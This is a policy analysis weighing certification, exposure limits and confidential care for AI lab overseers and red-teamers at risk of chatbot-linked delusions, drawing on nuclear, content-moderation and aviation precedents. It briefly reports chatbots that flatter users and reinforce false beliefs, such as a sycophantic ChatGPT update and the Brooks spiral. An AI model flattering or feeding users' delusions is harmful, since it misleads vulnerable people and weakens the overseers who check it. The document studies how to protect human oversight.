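Employers in other fields already impose such checks. Operators of civilian nuclear plants test their staff for drugs at random. Some US government agencies require a psychological exam before they approve a security clearance, according to Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues in *The Personnel Vetting Process*. People who work with nuclear explosives see a psychologist every year. A lab with several thousand staff might need to certify only a few dozen of them, and anyone who failed a check could do other work on full pay. That burden looks small compared with the theft or reckless release of a dangerous model.

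### How the Human Reliability Program works

The closest existing model is the US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program for people with access to nuclear explosives and the material for them. Its rules, *Human Reliability Program* (Code of Federal Regulations, title 10, part 712), apply to contractors as well as government employees.

Three kinds of post automatically require certification. The first gives access to Category I quantities of nuclear material, which are the most strictly controlled, or responsibility for moving or guarding them. The second involves work with nuclear explosives or selected components, and the third gives access to information about weak points in the protection of shipments. A site manager can also nominate any other post whose holder could significantly affect national security or cause "unacceptable damage", but a senior official must approve the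 nomination.

Candidates must already hold a Q clearance, which allows access to top-secret information. They sign releases so that the department can collect and share information about them. They must also take a course on the programme and pass four reviews before they start, then repeat the reviews at least every 12 months.

| Annual review | Who carries it out | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
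| Supervisory review | The worker's supervisor | Anything the supervisor knows first-hand about reliability, including stress and changes in behaviour |
| Medical assessment | A designated physician, with a psychologist | Physical and mental health, medication, and drug and alcohol use |
| Management evaluation | A programme manager | The results of the first two reviews, plus random drug and alcohol tests |
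| Security review | A personnel security specialist | The worker's security file |

The medical assessment includes a psychological evaluation. New candidates take a test and then have a semi-structured interview, in which the psychologist can vary the questions according to the answers. Workers repeat the interview every year and the test every third year, and the site's medical director can order further evaluations to resolve a concern. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the test to be "a scientifically validated instrument" for detecting tendencies that point to problems with reliability and judgement. No test for chatbot-linked delusions appears to have met that standard yet. The psychologist may give the results only to the physician and the medical director, who advise management on whether the worker is fit.

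The drug rules exclude anyone who has used a hallucinogen or had a flashback in the past five years. They would have barred the London patient, who had taken psilocybin mushrooms, from a certified post for five years, whatever part ChatGPT played in his illness.

Between reviews, the programme relies on workers to report themselves and each other. They must tell the medical staff immediately about any physical or mental condition that needs medication or treatment. They must also report anything that might make them, or a certified colleague, unreliable. The Department of Energy tells workers to report behaviour that is out of character, and its list of possible concerns includes moodiness and depression. After five consecutive days of sick leave, a worker must see medical staff in person before returning to normal duties.

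A supervisor who reasonably believes that a worker is unreliable must immediately take them off certified work, block their access to the material, and notify management within 24 hours. The worker gets written notice within five business days. The removal is a temporary precaution and is not in itself grounds for cutting the worker's pay or benefits. Managers then investigate and can reinstate the worker, extend the removal while the worker completes treatment or some other step, or revoke the certification.

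A worker whose certification is revoked has 20 working days to ask the site manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge. At a hearing, the worker can call witnesses and bring a lawyer, at their own expense. To win, they have to show that the decision was clearly erroneous or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification. The judge may not consider evidence that the worker has recovered since the decision. Either side can then ask an under secretary of the department for a final review.

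The July 2026 amendment doesn't change any of these steps. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), which was due to take effect on 13 July unless the department received significant objections first, adds expiry dates to many of the department's regulations. Most expire after one year, but the Human Reliability Program regulation expires after five because the department counts it among the rules that help protect its staff, facilities, materials and information. The Secretary of Energy can extend that date repeatedly, by up to five years at a time.

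### Doubt, and the duty to try other controls first

Two of the programme's rules matter especially for AI labs, and they have opposing effects. The first requires managers, and the judge at any appeal, to resolve doubt about a worker's eligibility in favour of national security or safety, and so against the worker. A worker can therefore lose certification without anyone having shown that they are ill or dangerous. An advocate of screening would defend this rule by arguing that the worker loses a particular set of duties, whereas wrongly certifying someone could kill many people.

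The other rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a manager to analyse the risks of a new kind of post before nominating it as one that requires certification. If tighter physical, administrative or other controls would make certification unnecessary, the site must adopt them where practicable.

An overseer's post isn't on the automatic list, so it would resemble the nominated kind. A lab that followed the nuclear rules would therefore have to try changing the job before it tested the person. It could require two people to approve a release, or make it technically impossible for anyone to move the weights alone. After that, few posts might still need certification, which makes the nuclear rules an awkward precedent for advocates who rely on them.

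The advocate can reply that a two-person rule works only if the second person judges independently. Brooks's best friend came to share his belief, and two overseers who have spent the same month with the same persuasive model could easily approve the same mistake. The US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating the people who share an authorisation, to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation could also help against a shared false belief, if the new partner hasn't been talking to the model too.

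### What people have proposed for AI labs

Proposals to vet AI lab staff are now fairly detailed, but they aim mainly to catch spies and thieves. Thiergart and colleagues wrote theirs for the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants labs to withstand the most capable state attackers. Their preliminary draft of March 2026 sorts every job at a lab into one of five sensitivity levels. All staff would fill in a "Private SF-86", a background form modelled on the US government's. At the top two levels, the lab would also interview employees and their referees to assess character and reliability. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

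Other obligations increase with the level. From the third level up, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they must accept restrictions that continue after they leave the job. Two people must authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models.

The draft's personnel rules include no psychological test or medical assessment, though they leave the detailed vetting criteria to a separate framework document. The insider-threat team includes security, legal and human resources staff, but the draft doesn't mention a clinician.

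Adding a psychologist to this scheme would not be enough, because its levels depend on access to models and critical infrastructure. The highest level is for custodians of the weights, who may seldom talk to a model. A character researcher who talks to one all day could be a level or two lower. The lab could therefore miss the people most exposed to conversations that might impair them, even though it would test those with the most power to do harm.

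The US government has offered to help with vetting. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump told several officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days to secure the country's most advanced AI, including against rivals who copy a model by training another on its outputs. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared intelligence on threats and joint red-team exercises. The memorandum does not mention psychological assessment. One of the officials it names is the Secretary of Energy, whose department runs the nuclear programme. A lab might therefore be able to get advice on certification from that department, but the memorandum does not oblige it to help.

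*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the legal and policy site Just Security, recommends deeper checks for staff who query unreleased models or run evaluations on weapons and cyberattacks, and the strictest checks for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. That is close to the group an advocate of screening would choose, but the article is about foreign nationals and export controls. For the most sensitive jobs, it recommends adapting the government's security clearance guidelines, and it names foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability as factors. It doesn't propose psychological testing.

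Research from RAND, a US policy institute, is more compatible with a psychological component. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe what a lab would need to protect its research know-how from increasingly capable adversaries. The top two of their five levels involve "government-standard personnel vetting", isolated facilities, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect such measures to reshape how a lab works, and they stop short of recommending them. Their summary doesn't mention psychological exams, and the government standard varies.

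Walsh and colleagues describe federal vetting as a process of up to six steps: a conditional job offer, a questionnaire, initial checks, a background investigation, a decision and continuous vetting. At the decision stage, only some agencies add a polygraph, a medical exam or a psychological exam. A companion guide from RAND lists "Psychological Conditions" among the guidelines for clearances, so officials can consider someone's mental health even when nobody has tested it.

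Continuous vetting of people with security clearances would probably not detect a delusion. It consists mainly of automated checks on terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious finances, crime, credit problems and public records, plus any that a particular agency adds. An overseer who believed a model was giving them secret instructions could pass every check. People with clearances must also report worrying behaviour in themselves and others, and these reports are more likely to reveal a delusion.

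These proposals are designed to detect disloyalty, or pressures that might lead to it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on AI systems as insider threats, describes human insiders as people who betray others' trust in ways that could cause harm. But a deluded overseer might be entirely loyal and believe they were saving the company, or the world. An advocate of screening can borrow graded levels from these proposals, but would have to take psychological screening from the nuclear programme.

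### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear worker's psychological evaluation can't go ahead until the employer gives the psychologist a job task analysis, which sets out what the job requires. Such an analysis is fairly easy to write for someone who guards a shipment or follows a fixed procedure to assemble a component. It would be harder to write for a red-teamer, whose job is to find out what a model does when pushed in ways nobody has tried. The work calls for scepticism, but also for enough imagination to follow a strange idea for a while, and a psychologist would have trouble saying how much of either is safe.

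Nuclear managers also have firm limits for some common impairments. A worker with a breath alcohol reading of 0.02 goes home for 24 hours, and workers may not drink in the eight hours before scheduled work with nuclear explosives. No equivalent measurement exists for a delusional spiral, and nobody knows how many hours of working with a model are too many.

The programme also covers vaguer problems by requiring supervisors to report "any unusual conduct" that tends to show someone is unreliable. That rule would work badly at an AI lab, where some overseers are paid to consider whether a model is deceiving them or might be conscious. A supervisor who treated odd ideas as symptoms would report some of the best researchers along with anyone who was ill.

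A more serious difficulty is that the work itself may cause the impairment. For nuclear workers, alcohol, drugs and most illnesses come from outside the job, so it makes sense to check people on the way in. But if long conversations with a model can start a spiral in a healthy person, a clean result on the first day is weak evidence about that person's condition three months later. Screening for past psychosis would also miss many cases, because most of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use were in their first episode.

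Annual reviews are also too far apart. If an overseer had a three-week spiral like Brooks's, a yearly appointment with a psychologist, timed independently, would have about a 6% chance of falling within it. Between reviews, the programme would have to rely on supervisors and colleagues. They might notice that someone had stopped sleeping, but they might see very little if the overseer worked alone and under confidentiality rules.

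The rule on doubt is the worst fit for overseers. Taking a nuclear worker off duty is usually safe, because another certified person can do the same task. But an overseer may be the only person who has noticed something wrong with a model, and may not yet be able to prove it. The OpenAI testers who had misgivings about the sycophantic ChatGPT update were in much the same position, and they were right. A lab that removed such people whenever it doubted their judgement would lose some of the warnings it employs them to give. A company in a hurry to release a model could also abuse the rule.

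### Does certification prevent incidents?

The Human Reliability Program's long existence does not show that it works. The Code of Federal Regulations requires sites to update their programme plans every two years and each medical director to submit an annual summary of medical activity, but the rules do not require anyone to measure whether certification prevents accidents or thefts. When the Department of Energy set the programme to expire after five years instead of one, it cited what the programme protects and gave no figures on incidents avoided.

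Such figures would be hard to produce. Everyone in these posts must be certified, so there is no uncertified group to compare them with. A worker whom managers remove might never have caused harm, and some unsuitable people presumably never apply because they expect to fail. An absence of disasters could equally be due to the guards, locks and two-person rules.

Research on security clearances doesn't fill the gap. For *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience*, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) interviewed stakeholders and attended industry listening sessions to find ways to improve the process for applicants without weakening the government's ability to judge who is trustworthy. They didn't test how well the government makes that judgment.

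Drug testing is easier to assess because it regularly produces results that a regulator can count. In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian plants, proposes a "risk-informed reduction" in the annual rate of random testing for most employees of the companies it licenses.

A lab would have far less evidence, too little to learn from its own record whether certification was preventing anything. Suppose it certified 200 overseers and they became deluded at Scott Alexander's estimated rate of one in 10,000 a year. It could expect one case every 50 years. If overseers were at ten times the usual risk, it would still see only one every five years, and most cases would probably not lead to a stolen model or a bad release.

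An advocate can accept all this and still favour certification, since people take precautions against rare disasters without waiting for statistics. But the argument then depends on how severe the harm would be and whether the checks would plausibly catch the problem in time. The nuclear record provides little evidence about timing, because the programme's annual reviews were not designed to detect a three-week delusional spiral.

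### A certification scheme for overseers

A lab could certify overseers using the outline of the nuclear programme, but it would have to change much of the detail. It would first list the posts that let one person acting alone release a model, disable its safeguards or move its weights. It would then add a second approver wherever practicable, preferably someone who has had little contact with the model. Only people who still held that power alone would need certification, though an evaluator might also need it if a release depended on findings that nobody else could check. Hours spent with a model would determine how often these people were assessed, but would not be enough on their own to require certification.

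New overseers would talk to a clinician about sleep, drug use and how they use chatbots outside work. Whether the clinician could also ask about psychiatric history depends partly on employment law. After that, an annual interview would be too infrequent. Overseers would need a short check every two weeks during periods of heavy conversation with a model. At least one check would then fall within a spiral as long as Brooks's, though the person might still seem well. The clinician would tell managers only whether the overseer was fit for the work, fit with restrictions, or unfit.

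The supervisor would look at the overseer's work instead of their health, checking whether the transcripts support the overseer's conclusions and whether the overseer has stopped showing drafts to colleagues. A reviewer could check the conclusions against logs of prompts to internal models and the responses. Just Security already recommends that labs keep these logs for export-control reasons.

Overseers would have to report warning signs in themselves and their colleagues, as nuclear workers do, but from a much shorter list. The list might include several nights with almost no sleep, more secrecy about conversations with a model than confidentiality requires, a belief that the model has chosen them for a mission, and acting on the model's instructions outside the task. It would not include opinions about whether models are conscious. The proposed signs come from published cases and common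 sense, and nobody has validated them as a set.

If someone caused concern, the lab would move them the same day, on full pay, to a job without model contact. A colleague who had not worked with the model would recheck their recent reports. Any warning they had raised would stay open until someone else had tested it, so that the lab couldn't dismiss a finding by questioning the health of the person who made it.

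Under a weaker version of the rule on doubt, doubt alone could justify removing an overseer for a few weeks, but permanent removal would require evidence that the person was unfit. People with no stake in the release would hear appeals. Unlike the judge in the nuclear programme, they would consider evidence of recovery, because a delusion can pass as quickly as Brooks's did.

The lab could also copy the new expiry date but set a shorter term. The scheme might end after two years unless the lab published how many people it had checked, how many it had removed, and how many of those removals it had later reversed. Those numbers would be too small to show whether the scheme had prevented any harm, but they would show how often it had taken people off the work without good reason.

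## The case for limiting exposure instead of selecting people

Exposure limits reduce every overseer's contact with the model, on the assumption that some people on any team are vulnerable and nobody knows which ones. Unlike certification, they don't require anyone to decide which overseers are fit for the work. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to limit overseers' hours because of chatbot-linked delusions, so an advocate would have to build one from general occupational health, research on the strain of red-teaming, and content moderation (reviewing posts that may break a platform's rules).

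Occupational health specialists usually try to control a hazard before they select workers who can tolerate it. If a solvent makes factory workers ill, the employer looks for a safer solvent, improves the ventilation, or shortens the time people spend near the fumes. According to OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, European law requires employers to protect workers' health, including mental health, in every aspect of their work.

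Limiting exposure makes particular sense when vulnerability is hard to see, as it is before a first episode of psychosis. Mistakes do less harm too, because an unnecessary cap takes away a few hours of an overseer's testing a week, while a false alarm on a screening test could lose them the job. A lab can also impose a cap without learning anything about anyone's health.

However, limits can prevent illness only if contact with the model contributes to it, and heavy use may be a symptom instead of a cause. An advocate could reply that a cap would at least make the symptom visible. Without one, a tester who talks to a model until midnight looks dedicated, but a two-hour limit would give colleagues a reason to ask what is going on.

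### How red-teaming strains people

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming is a workplace hazard because testers help to create the material they examine, whereas content moderators look at what other people have made. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, a tester may study how white supremacists talk, write to the model as one of them, press it until it complies, record the result and start again. Pendse and colleagues call this work "interactional labor".

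There are two reasons to think that taking part in harm is worse for people than watching it. US veterans who had killed someone in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had been exposed to. And in a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. The stress response was weaker, but still present, when the character communicated only by text. Knowing that a model is a machine may therefore not protect a tester completely.

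Pendse and colleagues are most concerned about moral injury, the guilt and shame that follow when people act against their own values. They cite interviews in which red-teamers described nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and the most skilful felt worst about themselves.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is little direct evidence on red-teamers. Some of it is reassuring, such as an early Anthropic study in which testers felt positive about their tasks. Results were more mixed in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), an experiment in which 20 people probed AI systems for bias against groups they belonged to. Their distress rose, and five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 of the 20 said the 45-minute session was too short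 and were disappointed to stop. People may be poor judges of when to end a session, even when the work upsets them.

Pendse and colleagues look for protective measures in four professions whose work resembles some part of red-teaming.

| Profession | What the work has in common | Measures for individuals | Measures for organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing a malicious character | "De-roling" exercises that separate the performer from the part | Group debriefings, and separate accounts or chat apps for testing |
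| Mental health professionals | Thinking constantly about harm | Seeing the job as part of a wider effort | Varied assignments |
| Conflict photographers | Recording disturbing material | A personal list of warning signs, and rituals before and after a session | In-house staff who know the work and can spot distress |
| Content moderators | Reviewing such material over and over | Smaller images, no sound, and reminders of harmless content | Paid peer supporters, and counsellors who are independent of the employer |

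Pendse and colleagues also suggest a professional body for red-teamers, similar to an actors' union, that could bargain for a minimum recovery time. It could also let testers from rival companies talk about how the work feels without revealing what they found. These proposals are plausible, but Pendse and colleagues drew them from other jobs and did not test any of them on red-teamers.

### From trauma to delusion

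Preventing delusion differs from preventing trauma because a delusional spiral can be exhilarating. Most people are relieved to get away from traumatic material, but a person in a delusional spiral wants to go back, as Allan Brooks kept doing despite his doubts.

Some of the borrowed measures are therefore poorly suited to preventing delusion. Conflict photographers treat disturbing images like radiation and learn their own signs of overexposure, such as drinking more, missing deadlines or feeling sick. This method depends on the person noticing that something is wrong, and someone in a delusional spiral may feel better than they have in years. Pendse and colleagues also want employers to give red-teamers a stronger sense of purpose by presenting the job as part of a mission to protect society. This is sensible for a demoralised tester but could harm one who has started to believe that a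 model has chosen them for something important.

The comparison with actors is more useful. Pendse and colleagues cite cases of performers who mistook a character's thoughts for their own or re-enacted parts of a role while psychotic. They also cite reports of content moderators who adopted the fringe views they were reviewing. Those moderators are probably the nearest parallel to a deluded overseer, since repeated exposure seems to have changed their beliefs about the world. But it's unclear from these reports how often this happens, and the posts they reviewed couldn't reply or adapt to the reader as a chatbot does.

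De-roling would be especially relevant to a tester who pretends to be deluded in order to see how a model responds. After an afternoon of claiming to have discovered a new physics, the tester could spend ten minutes writing, in a file the model never sees, what the character believed and why it was false.

The most important argument for exposure limits is that "oversight degrades the overseer" (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, August 2026). People who supervise AI agents for long stretches get tired, approve actions they haven't read properly, and gradually lose the skill to catch mistakes. The paper recommends enforced breaks, rotation and shifts, among other measures, and notes that these still work when a person's judgement is failing, because they don't rely on the person to notice.

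This is a large advantage over self-monitoring when the problem is a delusion. However, Mitchell and colleagues are mainly concerned with fatigue and complacency, and they have not tested their measures. They mention research on real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs became less accurate while the users rated the conversations favourably. People in that position would have little reason to limit their own exposure.

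### What each limit would do

A cap on session length limits how far a spiral can develop before the person has to stop. At two hours a day, Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT would have taken five months instead of three weeks, giving him many more chances to hear a second opinion. But a cap doesn't stop a spiral from starting. Brooks's started within a few dozen messages, and the writer of the Reboot account spiralled on one to two hours of use a day, which most caps would allow.

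A ban on solitary overnight sessions addresses a different danger. Nobody is around to interrupt a tester at two in the morning, so the session ends only when the tester decides to end it. The ban also protects sleep, and lack of sleep is a suspected risk factor. A lab could enforce it by closing its testing tools to people at seven in the evening and running only automated tests overnight. For work that can't wait until morning, Mitchell and colleagues suggest dividing long tasks into shifts so that each person can rest.

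Testers can work in pairs, with one typing while the other watches. The watcher can object to a nonsensical idea before the model has written pages in support of it. Partners can become enthusiastic about the same idea, so the lab would need to change the pairs regularly.

It would also help to have an uninvolved colleague read the transcript of a long conversation within a day or two. The colleague would get the whole story at once, as Gemini eventually received it in Brooks's case, and would check whether the transcript supports the tester's conclusions, without trying to diagnose the tester.

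If the lab turns memory off and starts each session with a fresh context, the model has no earlier story to continue, unlike ChatGPT in its conversation with Brooks. But the tester still remembers the story and can bring it back in the first message. For any surprising claim, it would be safer to have a colleague ask a fresh model about it in their own words.

Rotation keeps people away from the model for longer. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving staff between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. With the second version, overseers would also regularly find out what they think without a model's help. A few weeks away might also let a false belief fade. Separation usually has this effect in folie à deux, but it is only a guess that time away from a chatbot works the same way.

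Separating testing from approval does nothing for the tester's health, but it protects the public if the other limits fail. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a related rule, that nobody should oversee a system if they benefit when its output is approved. Testers who have become attached to a model have something to gain from its release even if they own no shares in the company.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in a system's output. If an overseer misses one, the organisation can give them a break or rotate them to other work. This would be a better test of tiredness than of delusion, since a deluded person may be very alert. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results in performance reviews.

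### Evidence from content moderation

Content moderators have worked under exposure limits for years, so their experience is the best available guide to whether limits work. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, which draws on a survey of 206 moderators, lists strict time limits first among its eight demands. OSHwiki recommends hourly, daily or weekly caps, frequent breaks, and alternation between disturbing and neutral material. According to *HateBuffer* (2025), a standard recommendation is a break of seven and a half minutes after 50 minutes of review, but the best length and frequency are still open questions. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022) proposes scheduled rotation and long breaks like academic sabbaticals. However, no trial appears to have tested rotation by assigning some moderators to rotate and others not to.

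The evidence on caps on exposure is indirect. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Those who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale of psychological distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, who scored almost the same as those who saw it less often. If the exposure caused the distress, days without such content may help more than shorter daily exposure. But the survey recorded how often moderators saw content they found distressing, and those who were already unwell may have found more of it distressing.

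*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of hours a day moderators spent on distressing content did not predict the severity of their PTSD or depression. This was true of both the 166 moderators it surveyed who worked for international contractors and the 19 in the United States, whom it compared with 26 people in technical support or data labelling. Nearly half of the international group scored above the cut-off for probable depression.

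This is weak evidence against caps. The international moderators averaged three hours a day on such material and the American moderators averaged fewer than five, probably because their employers already limited their exposure. A study of people who all work within a limit can't show what would happen to them without one.

Moderators who rated their workplace culture as poor did have more severe depression in both samples. In the international sample, those who had discussed their work with fewer people also had worse depression and, among those exposed to trauma, worse PTSD. This finding is relevant to overseers whose confidentiality agreements stop them from talking about their work at home, although unhappy people may also talk less.

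The questionnaires probably overestimate how many moderators were ill. In the American group, five of the 19 scored above the PTSD cut-off on a questionnaire, but clinical interviewers diagnosed the disorder in only one.

The evidence for counselling is weaker than its popularity suggests. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their employer's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but their distress was not significantly lower. Moderators who worried about confidentiality did worse on every measure. Gillespie and colleagues argue that low use of counselling doesn't show that work is safe, because people who need help may stay away out of stigma or fear for their jobs. They criticise organisers who judged a red-teaming event safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists.

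The longest follow-up comes from TaskUs, an outsourcing company that gives its moderators resilience training during paid hours. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) tracked 311 of them. On a scale from 10 to 50, their average secondary trauma score was 21.1 in the first three months and 21.2 about a year later, while their average burnout score rose slightly, from 17.5 to 18.0.

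Stable scores are encouraging in a job that might wear people down, but they don't show that the training worked. The study had no comparison group, all the researchers worked for TaskUs, and only 131 people were left at the last measurement. TaskUs had also given every applicant a psychometric test meant partly to reject those at risk of harm, so the study can't separate the effects of selection from those of support.

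Employers have also tried to make the images that moderators see less harmful by altering them. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which moderators worked with either greyscale or blurred images for two weeks. Greyscale improved their positive mood, blurring reduced it, and neither changed their negative mood. The moderators also found blurred images frustrating. A lab that gave its testers a less flattering model would hinder their work even more, because part of their job is to find out how much the real model flatters people.

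None of these studies measured delusions. They support the general point that the amount of exposure and how an employer organises it may both affect mental health, but a lab can't use them to determine how many hours of conversation with a model are safe.

### One team's week under exposure limits

In a hypothetical example, a team of six red-teamers is testing an unreleased model. Each of them currently talks to it alone for 20 hours a week, which gives the lab 120 hours of conversation weekly.

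The lab introduces three rules. Each tester may hold three 50-minute sessions a day from Monday to Thursday, or up to ten hours a week, with a break of at least ten minutes after each session. Each week, two of the six testers do no live testing. The other four work in two pairs.

| Rules in force | People testing | Hours each | Hours of conversation per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, working alone | 20 | 120 |
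| Ten-hour cap | 6, working alone | 10 | 60 |
| Cap and rotation | 4, working alone | 10 | 40 |
| Cap, rotation and pairs | 4, in two pairs | 10 | 20 |

On a testing day, the sessions start at 10:00, 11:30 and 14:00, and nobody talks to the model after 15:00. Testers spend the rest of the day designing tests, running automated ones and writing up results. The two people off live testing read the transcripts. If reading takes half as long as the conversations did, they have ten hours of reading to share. On Friday the whole team compares notes without the model. Every three weeks, once each pair has had its week off live testing, the testers change partners.

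Over those three weeks, the cap reduces each tester's live contact from 60 hours to 20. Pairing testers then halves the amount of conversation the lab gets, leaving a sixth of what it had before. A sensible compromise would be to require pairs only for long or open-ended conversations, such as those about whether the model is conscious. A tester checking whether the model refuses to give instructions for a bomb can work alone, and the transcript readers can catch what a partner would have noticed.

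### What the limits would cost

The most serious drawback of limiting exposure is that it hinders testing. Much of the harm to users appears deep into long conversations, which a cap makes the hardest to test. Without limits, the team in the illustration could hold 300 hours of conversation, as much as Brooks had, in two and a half weeks. With all three rules, it would need 15 weeks, and a lab is unlikely to delay a release that long.

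Some of this could be recovered if several testers took turns in one long conversation, so that the model builds up a long context while no one spends more than a few hours in it. Each new tester would have to read the earlier conversation, which takes time but also brings in a fresh critic. The test wouldn't be quite realistic, because part of what drives a real spiral is one person becoming steadily more convinced.

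Models that play the user, as in SpiralBench, can hold long conversations without putting anyone at risk. But *AURA* (2024), a study of people who do this kind of work, notes concerns about how many harms automated red-teaming finds. Pendse and colleagues add that if machines take over the routine tests, people may be left with the strangest and most disturbing ones. A lab that reduces testers' hours this way might therefore make each hour more stressful.

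Rotation also wastes expertise. A tester who has worked with a model for weeks knows how it usually behaves and can tell when a new version behaves differently. The OpenAI testers who had misgivings about the sycophantic update were probably relying on that familiarity. A lab could keep some of this expertise by rotating people back to the same model after a break instead of giving them a different model each time.

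Limits are also easy to evade or suspend. Managers will want to lift them in the last week before a release, when testers are most tired and their findings matter most. Contractors do some of the red-teaming, and someone paid by the project has a reason to work past the limit. A freelancer could also work 20 hours a week for two companies that each allow ten. EU workplace safety law generally doesn't cover the self-employed, so a lab that wanted to protect freelancers would have to write the limits into their contracts.

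Limits on exposure at work don't apply at home. After a shift, an overseer can spend all night discussing the same ideas with a public chatbot, with no work partner watching. OSHwiki suggests that employers advise moderators to limit their personal use of the platforms they moderate, and a lab could give its overseers similar advice about chatbots. To enforce it, however, the lab would have to monitor what they do at home.

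## The case for confidential care and safer models instead of staff testing

Opponents of testing overseers can argue that staff will hide their symptoms from an employer who might take them off the job, so testing makes illness harder to find. They can also argue that the danger comes from the model, and that a lab should make its models safer before it examines its employees. Nobody appears to have published either argument with overseers in mind. The best evidence about hiding symptoms comes from airline pilots, and the evidence about models comes from tests of how chatbots reply to users with delusions.

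### Why pilots keep quiet

Airline pilots in the United States need a medical certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to work. About 2,500 doctors examine pilots for the agency. According to the FAA's *Mental Health & Aviation Medical Clearances Aviation Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2024), these doctors can issue the certificate, deny it, or defer the decision to the agency's own medical staff. Pilots must declare any history of mental disorder, including depression and anxiety, and the doctor must deny or defer certification for anyone with psychosis.

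The exam depends heavily on what pilots choose to disclose, and they can lose money by being honest. Campion, Danan and colleagues (2024) studied the system for the FAA at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Their paper, *Bowtie Analysis of Pilot Depression and Barrier-Based Risk Management*, reports that in 2022 the agency took an average of 105 days to process an application from a pilot with a single new mental health diagnosis. That excludes the time a pilot needs to get treatment and show that they have recovered. Meanwhile the pilot can't fly and may lose most of their income.

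Many pilots therefore avoid doctors or withhold information from them. Scientific American's *It's Time to Act on Pilots' Mental Health* reports that 56% of 5,170 American and Canadian pilots said they had avoided care for physical or mental illness. In a survey described in Fox News' *Pilots find it difficult to reach out for health treatment*, 78.6% of pilots had worried that seeking care could affect their careers. In a 2023 study, 72% of military pilots admitted avoiding care for fear of losing their flying status.

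Pilots' fear is out of proportion to the risk of a permanent ban. In *Fact Checking Medical Myths in Aviation*, the FAA says it ultimately denies only 0.1 to 0.2% of applicants who disclose a health issue and complete the process. The agency concedes that approval can take a lot of time and money, and that the system gives people a reason not to disclose health issues. A lab probably couldn't win its overseers' trust just by telling them that hardly anyone fails the screening.

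The danger caused by nondisclosure is harder to estimate. Campion and colleagues cite a review of 202 fatal US aviation accidents in 2015, in which undisclosed medical problems may have contributed to ten. Eight or nine of the ten involved substance use or psychiatric problems, but none involved an airline flight.

Campion and colleagues also asked experts how well various safeguards would work against the effects of depression. The answers varied with the symptom.

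| Safeguard | Poor memory or attention | Suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | Good | Very poor |
| Neuropsychological testing | Very good | Poor |
| Trusted peer support | Unknown | Good |
| Easy access to counselling | Not rated | Very good |

These ratings are opinions, and there was too little evidence for peer support to form a firm one. But the pattern makes sense, because a pilot can easily deny thinking about suicide but can't easily fake a fast reaction time. An overseer with a delusion, such as believing that a model has chosen them for a mission, can likewise keep quiet about it and do well on a test of attention.

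The FAA has also considered testing every pilot's psychological health. FLYING Magazine's *FAA Seeks Improved Pilot Mental Health Evaluations* reports that experts did not recommend it, because they saw no convincing evidence that it would improve safety or justify its cost.

### The Germanwings crash

The strongest counterexample is Germanwings Flight 9525. In March 2015 its co-pilot, who had severe depression, deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps and killed all 150 people on board. French investigators found that a private doctor had suspected psychosis two weeks before the crash and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. None of the doctors treating him told the airline or the aviation authorities.

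Confidentiality failed badly in this case, and a lab that promised its overseers complete confidentiality would risk the same failure. The investigators criticised Germany for not giving clear guidance on when a threat to the public outweighs a patient's privacy. Doctors had to guess, and could be prosecuted if they wrongly broke a confidence.

The crash also gives little support for testing, since the co-pilot held a valid medical certificate from an exam the previous summer. Investigators thought he might have hidden his illness from his employer because he feared losing the right to fly and had no insurance against the lost income. Secure pay might have given him a reason to stop flying, and with a clear rule, his doctors would have known what to do if he didn't.

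### Schemes that pilots use

The scheme that American pilots praise most, the Human Intervention Motivation Study, is fairly strict. Despite its name, it is a treatment programme. It monitors pilots recovering from alcohol or drug problems and offers them a set route back to work. According to the programme, 85% of participants stay abstinent in the long term. Pilots told Campion and colleagues that the programme was "tough but fair". They complained much more about the process for depression and anxiety, because they couldn't tell how long it would take or whether they would fly again.

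This is a problem for opponents of testing, because it suggests that pilots will accept intrusive checks if they know what will happen to them afterwards. Advocates of certification could offer overseers the same certainty.

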